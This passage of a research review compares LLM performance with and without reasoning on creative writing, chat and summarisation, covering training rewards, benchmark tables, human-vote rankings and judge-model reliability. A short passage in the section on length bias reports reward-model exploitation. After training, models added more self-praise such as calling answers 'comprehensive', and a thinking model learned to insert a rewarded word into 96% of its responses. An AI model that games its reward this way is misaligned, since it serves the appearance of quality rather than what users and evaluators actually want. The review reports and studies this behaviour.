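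In the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each response with a reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A separate process reward scored the reflections. A reflection earned +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a fix in line with the rubric, and the final text carried out that fix. If it failed on any of these, it earned −1. The process reward is the average over all reflections, and for any response that at least tied, the total was:

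total reward = 0.25 × answer reward + 0.75 × process reward

A response that beats the reference and has three good reflections out of four gets a process reward of 0.5 and a total reward of 0.625. A response that only ties but has four good reflections gets a total of 0.875. One that wins with four bad reflections gets −0.5, less than the 0 for losing outright. The formula therefore gives the model more incentive to reflect properly than to write a better text.

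The next table shows how each kind of training changed Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score. Distillation here means fine-tuning on the output of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Revised final drafts only, with the reasoning removed | 76.70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.42 |
| Distillation | 78.82 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
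| Revised drafts with reflections | 80.71 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
| The same, with the process reward added | 83.80 |

The full method gained 12 points. Distillation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning gained 8.4 points, about 70% as much, without any special reflections. The best evidence that the reflections help is the 4-point difference between training on the revised drafts alone and training on the same drafts with their reasoning. This difference could overstate their benefit, since examples without reasoning may have taught the model to reason less. The process reward added another 1.6 points and shortened the reasoning by 20%.

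### How much is training towards the judge?

One language model wrote the rubrics, another applied them in training, and a third scored the results. WritingBench's critic was not one of the training judges, so the model was not simply learning the quirks of the critic that scored it. But judge models may have similar biases, and all of these worked from lists of criteria. Reinforcement learning against DeepSeek-V3.1's preferences, with no new examples of reasoning, raised the score by 6.6 points, about 11 times the effect of switching reasoning on. That gain may reflect better writing, a better fit to what judge models reward, or both, and the experiment cannot separate them.

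The second part may well be large. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.15) and Claude Sonnet 4 (81.76), which would be surprising if the scores measured what readers enjoy. Of the reflections that improved responses on WritingBench, about 20% corrected facts or logic and 10% dealt with unmet requirements. The other 70% improved completeness, clarity, coherence or depth, which are the kinds of qualities listed in the rubrics. Adding detail easily makes a response look more complete, and judge models also tend to favour longer answers.

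In a limited human check, three experts reviewed the judges' evaluations of 100 responses and agreed with about 90% of them. The experts could see the judge's score and reasons, and accepting a plausible assessment is easier than reaching the same one independently. The check also covered responses from an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer the trained model's writing.

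### What human readers prefer

*COIG-Writer* (2025), by the groups M-A-P and 2077AI, used human readers to assess a related idea. A hundred university students took published Chinese texts in 51 genres and, for each text, reconstructed a prompt that could have led to it and the decisions its writer might have made. This produced 1,665 examples, each with about 1,100 characters of reasoning and a text about twice as long. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples, alone or mixed with general data, and compared the resulting models with a version fine-tuned on 20,000 general examples. Four graduate students judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them.

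On 204 Chinese prompts, readers preferred the model trained on the creative examples and all 20,000 general ones in 62.75% of comparisons (95% interval roughly 56% to 69%). Preferences were evenly split when the model was trained with only 10,000 general examples, and its share fell to 35.78% with none. The best mixture won 46.46% of comparisons on English prompts, so there was no sign of a benefit in English. The Chinese result is evidence of better writing, but the comparison model was trained on neither the students' reasoning nor the texts, so fine-tuning on 1,665 good Chinese texts without any reasoning might have done as well.

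The largest source of human judgements on reasoning modes in current models is Arena (2026), a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its creative writing ratings of 22 November 2026 draw on 1.5 million votes. Claude Opus 4.7 was rated 1,489 at high effort and 1,482 in an entry with no effort label. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 7-point lead wins about 51% of the time.

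That lead is too small to distinguish from chance. In the creative writing ratings that Arena published on 3 March 2026, models with around 5,000 votes had margins of about ±9 points, and no model had a margin below ±6. The margin on the difference between two models is larger, at least ±8 points. The two entries also may not differ much. The one without a label presumably ran with thinking off, but Arena lists the same median cost of $0.06 per task for both, which would be odd if only one had reasoned at length.

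Among 16 pairs of models on the November board whose names differ only in a reasoning or effort label, the version with reasoning ranked higher in nine and lower in seven. The effect depends partly on the developer. The reasoning version ranked higher in six of seven Claude pairs. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked 37th without reasoning and 47th with it. For DeepSeek, the reasoning version ranked lower in three of four pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus ranked 107th without reasoning and 147th with it. However, ranks exaggerate small differences. On the March board, the 37th and 47th models were only 8 points apart.

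Models running at high, xhigh or max effort took the first 13 places in November. These are mostly the newest and strongest models, and some of them have no setting without reasoning, so their ranking can't be credited to reasoning.

Arena's rankings, which come from votes, also differ from WritingBench's. In the WritingBench scores that Liu and colleagues report, GPT-5 was first with 85.87, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 61st, Claude Sonnet 4 was 120th with thinking and 141st without, and GPT-5 at high effort was 163rd. Some of the difference may come from the business and legal documents in WritingBench, which few people would submit as creative writing. It is still a reason to be careful about assuming that readers would notice a gap of a few points on WritingBench.

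Readers seem more likely to favour reasoning on difficult requests. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of votes from December 2025, found that models with thinking typically rated 15 points higher on hard prompts from expert users than on general prompts, while models without thinking typically rated 9 points lower. The two groups contained different models, and many of the non-thinking ones were older, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining more on expert prompts without thinking (85 points) than with it (52 points).

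### Does reasoning make stories more alike?

Two studies compared stories written by the same weights with and without reasoning, and both found that reasoning made the stories somewhat more alike. A model's stories can all be good and still resemble one another, which matters much more to someone who wants twenty plot ideas than to someone who wants a single birthday poem.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used a judge model to pick which of two stories was more similar to a third. A high self-similarity score means that the judge often matched a model's story with another by the same model. Qwen3 scored 83.5 with reasoning off and 89.8 with it on. The thinking version of OLMo 3.1 was less repetitive than the non-thinking version, scoring 89.8 against 93.5, but these are two separately trained models. The paper concluded that reasoning has at most a mild effect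 on variety, and that the effect differs between model families.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured variety at successive stages of training. Higher scores mean more varied output, and these are for WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts:

| Model | Variety of stories |
|---|---|
| Base model, before any chat training | 0.540 |
| Instruct model after fine-tuning | 0.276 |
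| Instruct model, finished | 0.202 |
| Think model after fine-tuning | 0.240 |
| Think model, finished | 0.199 |
| Think model, finished, without its chain-of-thought | 0.245 |

Removing the chain-of-thought from the finished Think model raised variety by about a quarter, from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's score. Fine-tuning accounts for 88% of the Think model's loss of variety and 78% of the Instruct model's. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the base model, left the variety of its stories almost unchanged at 0.543. So the loss comes mainly from the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to behave as an assistant, and reasoning adds a smaller amount.

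The finished Instruct and Think models have almost identical scores, so comparing two differently trained models can miss the effect. This may be why *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found no systematic link between reasoning and variety. It compared reasoning models with other models by measuring how much each model's responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied responses. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, gave varied responses when asked for insights about customers but only moderately varied ones when asked for ideas.

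None of these studies measured whether the more varied stories were also worse. A model can increase variety by straying from the topic, so showing that reasoning does harm requires measuring quality as well as variety.

### Analysing stories

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LitVISTA*, suggest using story analysis as a stand-in for story writing, because if reasoning improved a model's grasp of how stories work, the improvement might show up in analysis first. They gave models chapters of classic English fiction with the event words already marked. For each event, the model had to decide whether it moves the plot forward, elaborates on something or suspends the action, and which other event it depends on. The overall score combines accuracy on the two tasks.

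Of ten models tested with and without thinking, five scored higher with it and five scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.52, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.40 to 0.26. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.05 to 0.68 at linking events but fell from 0.30 to 0.24 at identifying their roles. The roles are open to interpretation, and human annotators' agreement on them was only 0.49 before they resolved their differences. The test set contained only about ten chapters, so some of these changes may reflect the particular books.

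The results do not closely match the human votes on writing. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.5's score for analysis fell from 0.37 to 0.20, but Arena's voters ranked its creative writing slightly higher, at 27th instead of 33rd. Claude Sonnet 4.5's analysis score improved, while its rank for writing dropped. A developer choosing a reasoning setting for fiction would learn more from having readers compare the stories than from these scores.

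## Training a chat model to think before it answers

Reasoning can improve a small model's chat replies if developers train the model to reason about ordinary chat requests. The main evidence is a Princeton University paper, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). Its method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on three chat benchmarks to 44.0, compared with 35.8 after matching training without reasoning.

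### What RLMT rewards

RLMT combines the written reasoning of RLVR with the reward model of RLHF. In the table, x is the prompt, z is the reasoning, y is the response and y* is the known correct answer. The reward model's score is r, and E is the average over prompts and the model's outputs.

| Method | What the model writes | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | y | E[r(x, y)] |
| RLVR | z, then y | E[1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] |
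| RLMT | z, then y | E[r(x, y)] |

The reward model in RLMT scores only the response, but training also changes the reasoning, without anyone having to specify what good reasoning looks like. Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for six guests, two of them vegetarian. The model writes eight outputs, each with a plan and a menu. If plans that mention the vegetarians tend to lead to higher-scoring menus, GRPO makes every token of those higher-scoring outputs more likely, including the tokens of the plans.

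Bhaskar and colleagues also tried scoring the reasoning and the response together, but Llama-3.1-8B's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest that the reward model is poorly calibrated for scoring plans, which is plausible because it was trained on preferences between finished answers.

### The training runs

The team did 40 training runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using both the base versions and the chat-trained instruct versions. They tried three reinforcement learning algorithms, of which GRPO worked best. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

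These models do not normally plan before a chat reply, so most runs began with fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so the team asked it to write a plan before each response. For every thinking model, they trained a control on the same responses with the plans removed, then applied the same reinforcement learning. This isolates the effect of planning much better than comparing two commercial models would. In the "zero" runs, they skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with a prompt that asked for a plan.

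### Gains and losses

Each cell gives the control's score, then the thinking model's, both after GRPO. The chat column averages WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHardV2, all scored by judge models. MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
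| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero | 9.8 → 15.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 55.2 → 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero | 23.5 → 29.0 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 71.9 → 71.8 |

Thinking raised the chat average in all six pairs. With the other two algorithms, the thinking model scored higher in 11 of 12 pairs and tied in one. Results in the other columns are less consistent. Creative writing scores rose in five pairs but fell by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.5 points on MMLU-Redux. More than half of that MMLU-Redux loss was present after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

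Most of the improvement came from training without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.1 on chat before this training. The non-thinking control gained 25.7 points, and the thinking model gained 8.2 more than the control. The choice of reward model also mattered more than reasoning. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 14.8 on chat, less than half the score of the non-thinking control trained with the usual reward model.

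Some of the benefit came from fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the thinking versions of the two base models already led their controls by 4.4 and 6.8 points, and reinforcement learning narrowed those leads to 3.3 and 3.7. For the instruct models, reinforcement learning widened the leads, from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen. The zero runs started with no lead, because asking an untrained base model to plan slightly lowered its chat score.

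A prompt alone considerably lowered a much larger model's scores. When Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0 to 21.8 and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5. Sprague and colleagues, however, had found a mild benefit from planning. Bhaskar and colleagues report only one planning prompt, so part of the drop may come from its wording or the output format it required.

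### Training on mathematics does not carry over

Models that learned to reason on mathematics did poorly on the same chat tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 19.9 across the three chat benchmarks and creative writing, and the Qwen-based OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the four mathematics-trained models, averaged 37.4. The four RLMT models that started with fine-tuning averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on mathematics, because the RLMT models were trained against a reward model for chat and the others were not.

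In a smaller, more informative experiment, the team trained the fine-tuned thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on chat prompts, mathematics prompts or an equal mixture of the two.

| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |

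Training on mathematics improved mathematics performance but had little effect on chat performance. Training on a mixture of mathematics and chat kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and much of the gain in chat. A reasoning mode trained mainly on checkable problems may therefore do little for chat, but the two kinds of training are compatible.

### What the trained reasoning looks like

Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the plans that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model usually laid out sections and subsections in order and worked through a checklist. After training, it tended to list the constraints and subtopics first, group related ideas, and only then plan the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. For example, when asked for a thread of tweets, the trained model listed what the user had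 requested, planned the order of the tweets, checked the plan against the list and noted changes before writing.

The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged only about 260 reasoning tokens, whereas the models Chen and colleagues measured all used well over a thousand per chat prompt. With a 500-token reply, 260 reasoning tokens would give a token multiplier of about 1.5.

Cutting the reasoning off at 127 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the control, which was trained without plans. The team also inserted a sentence telling the model to re-analyse its plan, which doubled the reasoning to more than 512 tokens but raised the average by only about two points, to 37.5.

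### Do the judges just like longer answers?

Like judge models, people tend to favour longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can be more complete.

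Evaluators can adjust for length statistically. Scale AI models the chance that the first answer wins as:

P(first wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ · φ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two models, φ holds the differences in length, formatting and loading time, and γ is the estimated effect of each difference. Ranking the models by β alone removes the advantage they get from style. The adjustment dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes long answers, from fifth place to eighth.

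Two of the judged benchmarks in the RLMT paper make a similar correction. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, and the team ran ArenaHardV2 with style control. The paper describes no length correction for WildBench, where the judge uses a checked rubric for each prompt, or for the creative writing test. Thinking raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in all six GRPO pairs, by 3.0 to 13.1 points, and the ArenaHardV2 score in five of the six. Reinforcement learning also lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's responses by almost the same amount with thinking (170 words) as without (166). Length therefore probably explains little of the difference in scores between the thinking and non-thinking models.

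Thinking models may still exploit a reward model in other ways. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing self-praise, such as calling the answer "comprehensive", rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. In another test, the team added a reward bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses did, compared with 19% of the control's, though the control caught up by step 100.

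Bhaskar and colleagues themselves ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to its control 62% of the time. This agrees with the results from the judge models, but with only 50 prompts the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 74%, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Later experiments on small models

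Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, repeated the comparison using the Princeton team's training data and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but different reward models. They trained the model in 17 ways, each with and without thinking. The thinking version scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench in all 17 cases, and on ArenaHardV2 in 14. Its gains on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 points, well below the Princeton team's 13.1 for the same starting model. The thinking version was 3.7 points ahead after fine-tuning alone, so much of its advantage again came before reinforcement learning.

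Scoring the reasoning can help if the judge knows what to look for. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, had GPT-4o examine a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and list what good reasoning should consider. During training, a judge model scored the reasoning against this checklist. Good reasoning usually comes with a good answer, so the method pays a bonus only for the part of the checklist score that the answer's score does not predict:

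bonus ∝ max(0, checklist reward − α × answer reward)

If the checklist reward is 0.5, the answer reward 0.75 and the running ratio α 0.4, the prediction is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and the bonus is proportional to the difference, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, training with the bonus beat the same training without it on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with wins exceeding losses by 8 to 11 percentage points. R2-Write also rewards specific behaviour in the reasoning, namely useful revisions. The checklist study has no non-thinking control, so it can't show that reasoning beats answering directly.

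The main counter-evidence is *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta and two universities. They rewarded reasoning for making a reference answer more probable, using the reward log P(a* | x, z), where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning and a* is the reference answer. On mathematics with short answers, the reasoning became shorter at first and then recovered its length. On tasks with long answers that no program could check, it became very short and stayed that way, and the models did about as well as ones fine-tuned to answer directly. Adding a reward for longer reasoning preserved the reasoning but lowered performance.

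These results are compatible with RLMT because the rewards differ. A reference answer is only one of many good answers, and a plan may improve a reply without making the reference wording more likely. A reward model can score any good answer highly. The Meta experiments show that with some rewards, reinforcement learning doesn't make reasoning useful on open-ended tasks. Models trained on subjective checks of text can also end up reasoning less.

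### Larger models

The Princeton team lacked the computing power to train models larger than 8 billion parameters. The closest test on a larger model is in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) from the South Korean company NAVER, which describes a 31-billion-parameter medical model built from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. For open-ended medical conversations, NAVER first fine-tuned a model on model-written responses, then used reinforcement learning in which a judge model scored the final response against a rubric. NAVER then combined the resulting model with specialist models trained on questions that have reference answers.

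The table gives scores on two sets of health conversations, first without thinking and then with it. A judge model marked each reply against criteria written by physicians.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 → 23.80 | 37.92 → 41.97 |
| KMed-31B | 41.87 → 51.48 | 50.20 → 59.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.72 → 35.64 | 41.79 → 46.90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 → 36.14 | 62.36 → 66.45 |
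| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 → 42.26 | 67.94 → 69.20 |

Thinking raised the HealthBench Hard score by 0.85 points before NAVER's training and by 9.61 points afterwards. This is consistent with the RLMT result extending to larger models, but the comparison is less controlled. NAVER trained the thinking and non-thinking versions separately, and the non-thinking version covered one extra type of task. The scores are also not adjusted for length, although NAVER notes that longer responses tend to meet more criteria. Medical replies contain many facts that a rubric can check, so the gain may not carry over to casual conversation. The two proprietary models gained much less from thinking, and GPT-5.6-sol scored lower on HealthBench Hard with thinking than without it.

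Human votes on everyday chat show no general advantage for thinking in large models. In Scale AI's September 2025 ranking, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without thinking and 1,067 with it, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored higher without thinking. These scores are adjusted for loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, so the adjustment tends to lower the scores of thinking models. Without any style adjustment, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 each tied with their thinking versions, while Sonnet 4 still ranked higher without thinking.

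When Scale AI grouped direct comparisons between Claude versions by prompt difficulty, the thinking versions won more often on hard prompts, but thinking made little difference on the far more common easier ones. LMArena's votes on expert prompts mostly show the same pattern. The RLMT results may look better partly because WildBench and ArenaHardV2 consist of challenging requests. A developer whose users mostly ask simple questions can expect a smaller benefit than those benchmarks suggest.

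## Summarising documents with more and less reasoning

Extra reasoning does not reliably improve a model's summaries. The broadest test is Yuan and Zhang's *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2026, first posted in December 2025). They gave GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, a plain request for a summary and eight more elaborate prompts, and they also tested the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. Each system summarised 100 documents from each of eight datasets, covering news articles, groups of related news articles, text-message conversations, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, novels, and tables from scientific papers.

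### Eight ways to prompt for a summary

| Aim | Strategy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Organise the document | Chain-of-thought | Identifies the main people, dates and events, then writes |
| | Planning | Plans the style, length and content, then follows the plan |
| | Decomposition | Splits the document into chunks, summarises each, then merges the summaries |
| Gather material | Extraction | Copies out the most important sentences, then writes from them |
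| | Questions and answers | Writes questions about the document, answers them, then writes from the answers |
| | Citation | Lists supporting source sentences for each sentence of the summary |
| Check or choose | Self-consistency | Writes three summaries, then picks the best |
| | Iterative refinement | Writes a draft, then scores and revises it until it needs no more changes |

The chain-of-thought prompt is an odd test of chain-of-thought because it kept GPT-4.1 from writing out its reasoning. It told the model to identify the people, dates and events "internally" and to output only the summary, and GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode where it could do this.

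Most of the other strategies produce intermediate text, usually over two or three model calls. The question-and-answer method sends the whole document three times, which roughly triples the input charge for a long document.

### Similarity and faithfulness

Yuan and Zhang used two kinds of automatic score. ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with a human reference. ROUGE measures word overlap, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it gives some credit for paraphrase. SummaC and AlignScore measure faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the statements in the summary. Each uses a trained model and doesn't need the reference.

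A summary can easily score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Suppose the reference summary of a report on a factory fire gives the cause and the death toll. A summary that correctly gives the date and location instead is faithful but not much like the reference. One that gives the right cause but the wrong death toll is unfaithful, though it shares nearly all its words with the reference.

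True statements that the source doesn't contain also lower a summary's faithfulness score. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) saw this with summaries of research papers for general readers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. When their fact-checking software could use only the summarised paper as evidence, human summaries scored 0.689 and five models averaged 0.741. When it could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models', because the writers had added correct background information.

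### Is there a trade-off?

The table gives Yuan and Zhang's averages over the eight datasets, with no example summaries in the prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 19.2 | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 17.5 | 84.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| Planning | 16.8 | 84.9 | 29.5 | 60.3 |
| Decomposition | 17.4 | 85.1 | 30.7 | 67.3 |
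| Extraction | 19.7 | 86.1 | 33.8 | 61.7 |
| Questions and answers | 18.7 | 85.2 | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| Citation | 19.0 | 86.1 | 33.6 | 62.2 |
| Self-consistency | 19.9 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Iterative refinement | 19.8 | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 |
| o1 | 18.0 | 83.8 | 33.7 | 65.7 |
| o3 | 16.5 | 83.8 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 |

The plain prompt scored higher than all eight strategies on both measures of faithfulness, and only three strategies beat it on ROUGE, each by less than 0.7 points. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness scores, but its lead over plain GPT-4.1 was only 0.4 points on SummaC and 0.7 on AlignScore. When the prompt included two example summaries, GPT-5's AlignScore lead grew to 12.5 points, mainly because plain GPT-4.1's score fell from 72.2 to 57.6.

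Yuan and Zhang conclude that there is a trade-off, in which prompted strategies often bring summaries closer to the reference but make them less faithful, while reasoning models tend to do the opposite. Across the 12 systems, BERTScore and AlignScore have a correlation of −0.685 (p = 0.014). This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value, because the result depends on the choice of scores, and ROUGE and SummaC have a correlation of about +0.1 in the same averages. The negative correlation also comes largely from the gap between GPT-4.1 and the three reasoning models, and is only about −0.3 among the nine GPT-4.1 prompts.

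Some of the AlignScore figures also look doubtful. Self-consistency uses the exact plain prompt to write its three candidate summaries and returns one of them unchanged, so its summaries should be about as faithful as those from the plain prompt. Yet on one set of news articles, the plain prompt scored 83.5 on AlignScore and self-consistency scored 6.4. A real difference that large is very hard to believe, and people who rated both systems on other datasets found them almost equally faithful. The paper's detailed results also list identical faithfulness scores for chain-of-thought with and without examples on all eight datasets, which looks like a copying error.

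The strategies for organising a document produced summaries that reused the least of its wording. Yuan and Zhang measured abstractiveness, or how little of a summary's wording comes from the source. It was 66% to 67% for chain-of-thought, planning and decomposition, against 61% for the plain prompt and 59% for GPT-5. More abstractive summaries tended to score lower on both similarity and faithfulness. Rewording gives a model more chances to change the meaning, though both scores may also favour copied phrases.

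### More effort from the same model

Yuan and Zhang had GPT-5 summarise how-to guides, scientific papers and scientific tables at effort settings from minimal to high, so that only the amount of reasoning varied. As effort rose, two automatic measures of faithfulness fell, AlignScore steeply and SummaC more gently, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the model starts to "over-think" the source and fills gaps with its own inferences. Nobody rated these summaries by hand, so the evidence that they became less faithful comes entirely from AlignScore and SummaC.

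They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens with the plain prompt, and the results were much less consistent:

| Documents | Score | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | ROUGE | 0.2284 | 0.2278 | 0.1954 |
| | SummaC | 0.4831 | 0.4756 | 0.5317 |
| | AlignScore | 0.8779 | 0.9761 | 0.7472 |
| News articles | ROUGE | 0.2374 | 0.2423 | 0.2366 |
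| | SummaC | 0.3224 | 0.3275 | 0.3180 |
| | AlignScore | 0.4916 | 0.6156 | 0.5280 |
| Scientific tables | ROUGE | 0.1737 | 0.1769 | 0.1716 |
| | SummaC | 0.3074 | 0.2941 | 0.2957 |
| | AlignScore | 0.9886 | 0.9940 | 0.9871 |

On scientific papers, going from no reasoning to 1,024 tokens lowered AlignScore from 0.8779 to 0.7472 but raised SummaC from 0.4831 to 0.5317. Both scores are meant to measure faithfulness, so at least one of them is misleading here. AlignScore was highest at 256 tokens for all three kinds of document, which might mean that a little reasoning helps, but SummaC doesn't show the same pattern. In the two experiments, neither model's summaries became more like the references at the highest reasoning setting.

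### How a multi-step pipeline loses information

One of the how-to guides explains how to julienne vegetables, or cut them into thin sticks. According to the guide, two to three inches is the best length for cooking, though pieces for eating raw can be a little longer. The last step is to stack the slices and cut them into sticks 1/16 to 1/8 of an inch thick.

With decomposition, GPT-4.1 first split the guide into chunks, summarised each one and noted some supporting facts. A second call merged these into a final summary, which gave two to three inches as the length for all the sticks and omitted the condition about cooking. The second call received the chunk summaries and notes but not the guide itself, so it could not restore anything the first call had left out.

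With extraction, GPT-4.1 copied out the sentences it judged most important, then wrote a summary from them in a second call. The summary covered trimming the vegetable into a rectangular chunk but left out stacking the slices and cutting them into sticks, which are essential steps in making a julienne. In this case the second call did receive the whole guide, but its prompt was to preserve the essential facts that the extracted sentences supported, and a missing sentence was easy to overlook. Giving a later step the original document therefore does not guarantee that the model will use it to fill the gaps.

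GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 both kept the condition and the final cut. However, the human reference also gives the length as two to three inches without mentioning cooking, so a score based on similarity to that reference would not penalise decomposition for its mistake and might reward it.

### People and a judge model disagree

Two doctoral students rated summaries of scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to guides from five of the systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Yuan and Zhang also had a judge model rate summaries from all eight datasets with a method called GEval.

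| System | Faithfulness (judge model) | Faithfulness (people) | Completeness (people) | Conciseness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.97 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Self-consistency | 4.99 | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
| Decomposition | 4.98 | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| Extraction | 4.99 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 | 4.96 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

The judge model gave every system a nearly perfect score for faithfulness, between 4.96 and 4.99, while the students' ratings ran from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge ranked GPT-5 last and extraction level with the best, whereas the students ranked GPT-5 first and extraction last. The judge's scores were just as high on the three datasets that the students rated, so the different mix of documents does not explain the gap. Its scores also failed to reflect most of the lost content. It gave extraction 4.68 for completeness, compared with 2.77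 from the students.

A developer who used this judge to check summaries before publication would approve almost all of them, including those with mistakes. The judge would also be useless for choosing a reasoning setting, because its scores for the systems differ by only 0.03 points, while people noticed far larger differences. With only two human raters, the exact ratings are uncertain, but the gap between their scores and the judge's is more than half a point for every system, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

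Judge models seem to do better when they compare summaries directly. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked five judge models to rate and rank six summaries of the same document, one written by a person and five by models. On faithfulness, the judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 73% to 83% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes another remedy. Its judge model, FaithJudge, receives examples of unsupported statements marked by people, which substantially improved its automatic evaluations.

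The human ratings suggest that the vegetable example generalises only in part. Extraction scored lowest for completeness on all three kinds of document, so it seems to lose content routinely. Decomposition was less faithful than the plain prompt on how-to guides (4.15 against 4.60), but slightly more faithful on scientific papers and clearly more faithful on tables. Splitting a document may reduce faithfulness most when one part sets a condition on another.

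GPT-5's advantages came with longer summaries, which averaged 36% of the source's length, compared with 29% for plain GPT-4.1. The students rated GPT-5's summaries the least concise. Averaged over all three qualities, the two systems tied at 4.02. Which one is better depends on whether the reader wants full coverage or a quick overview.

### Reasoning models in other studies

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on summarising conversations. The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference summary, and the average time per summary. Each cell lists the non-reasoning model first.

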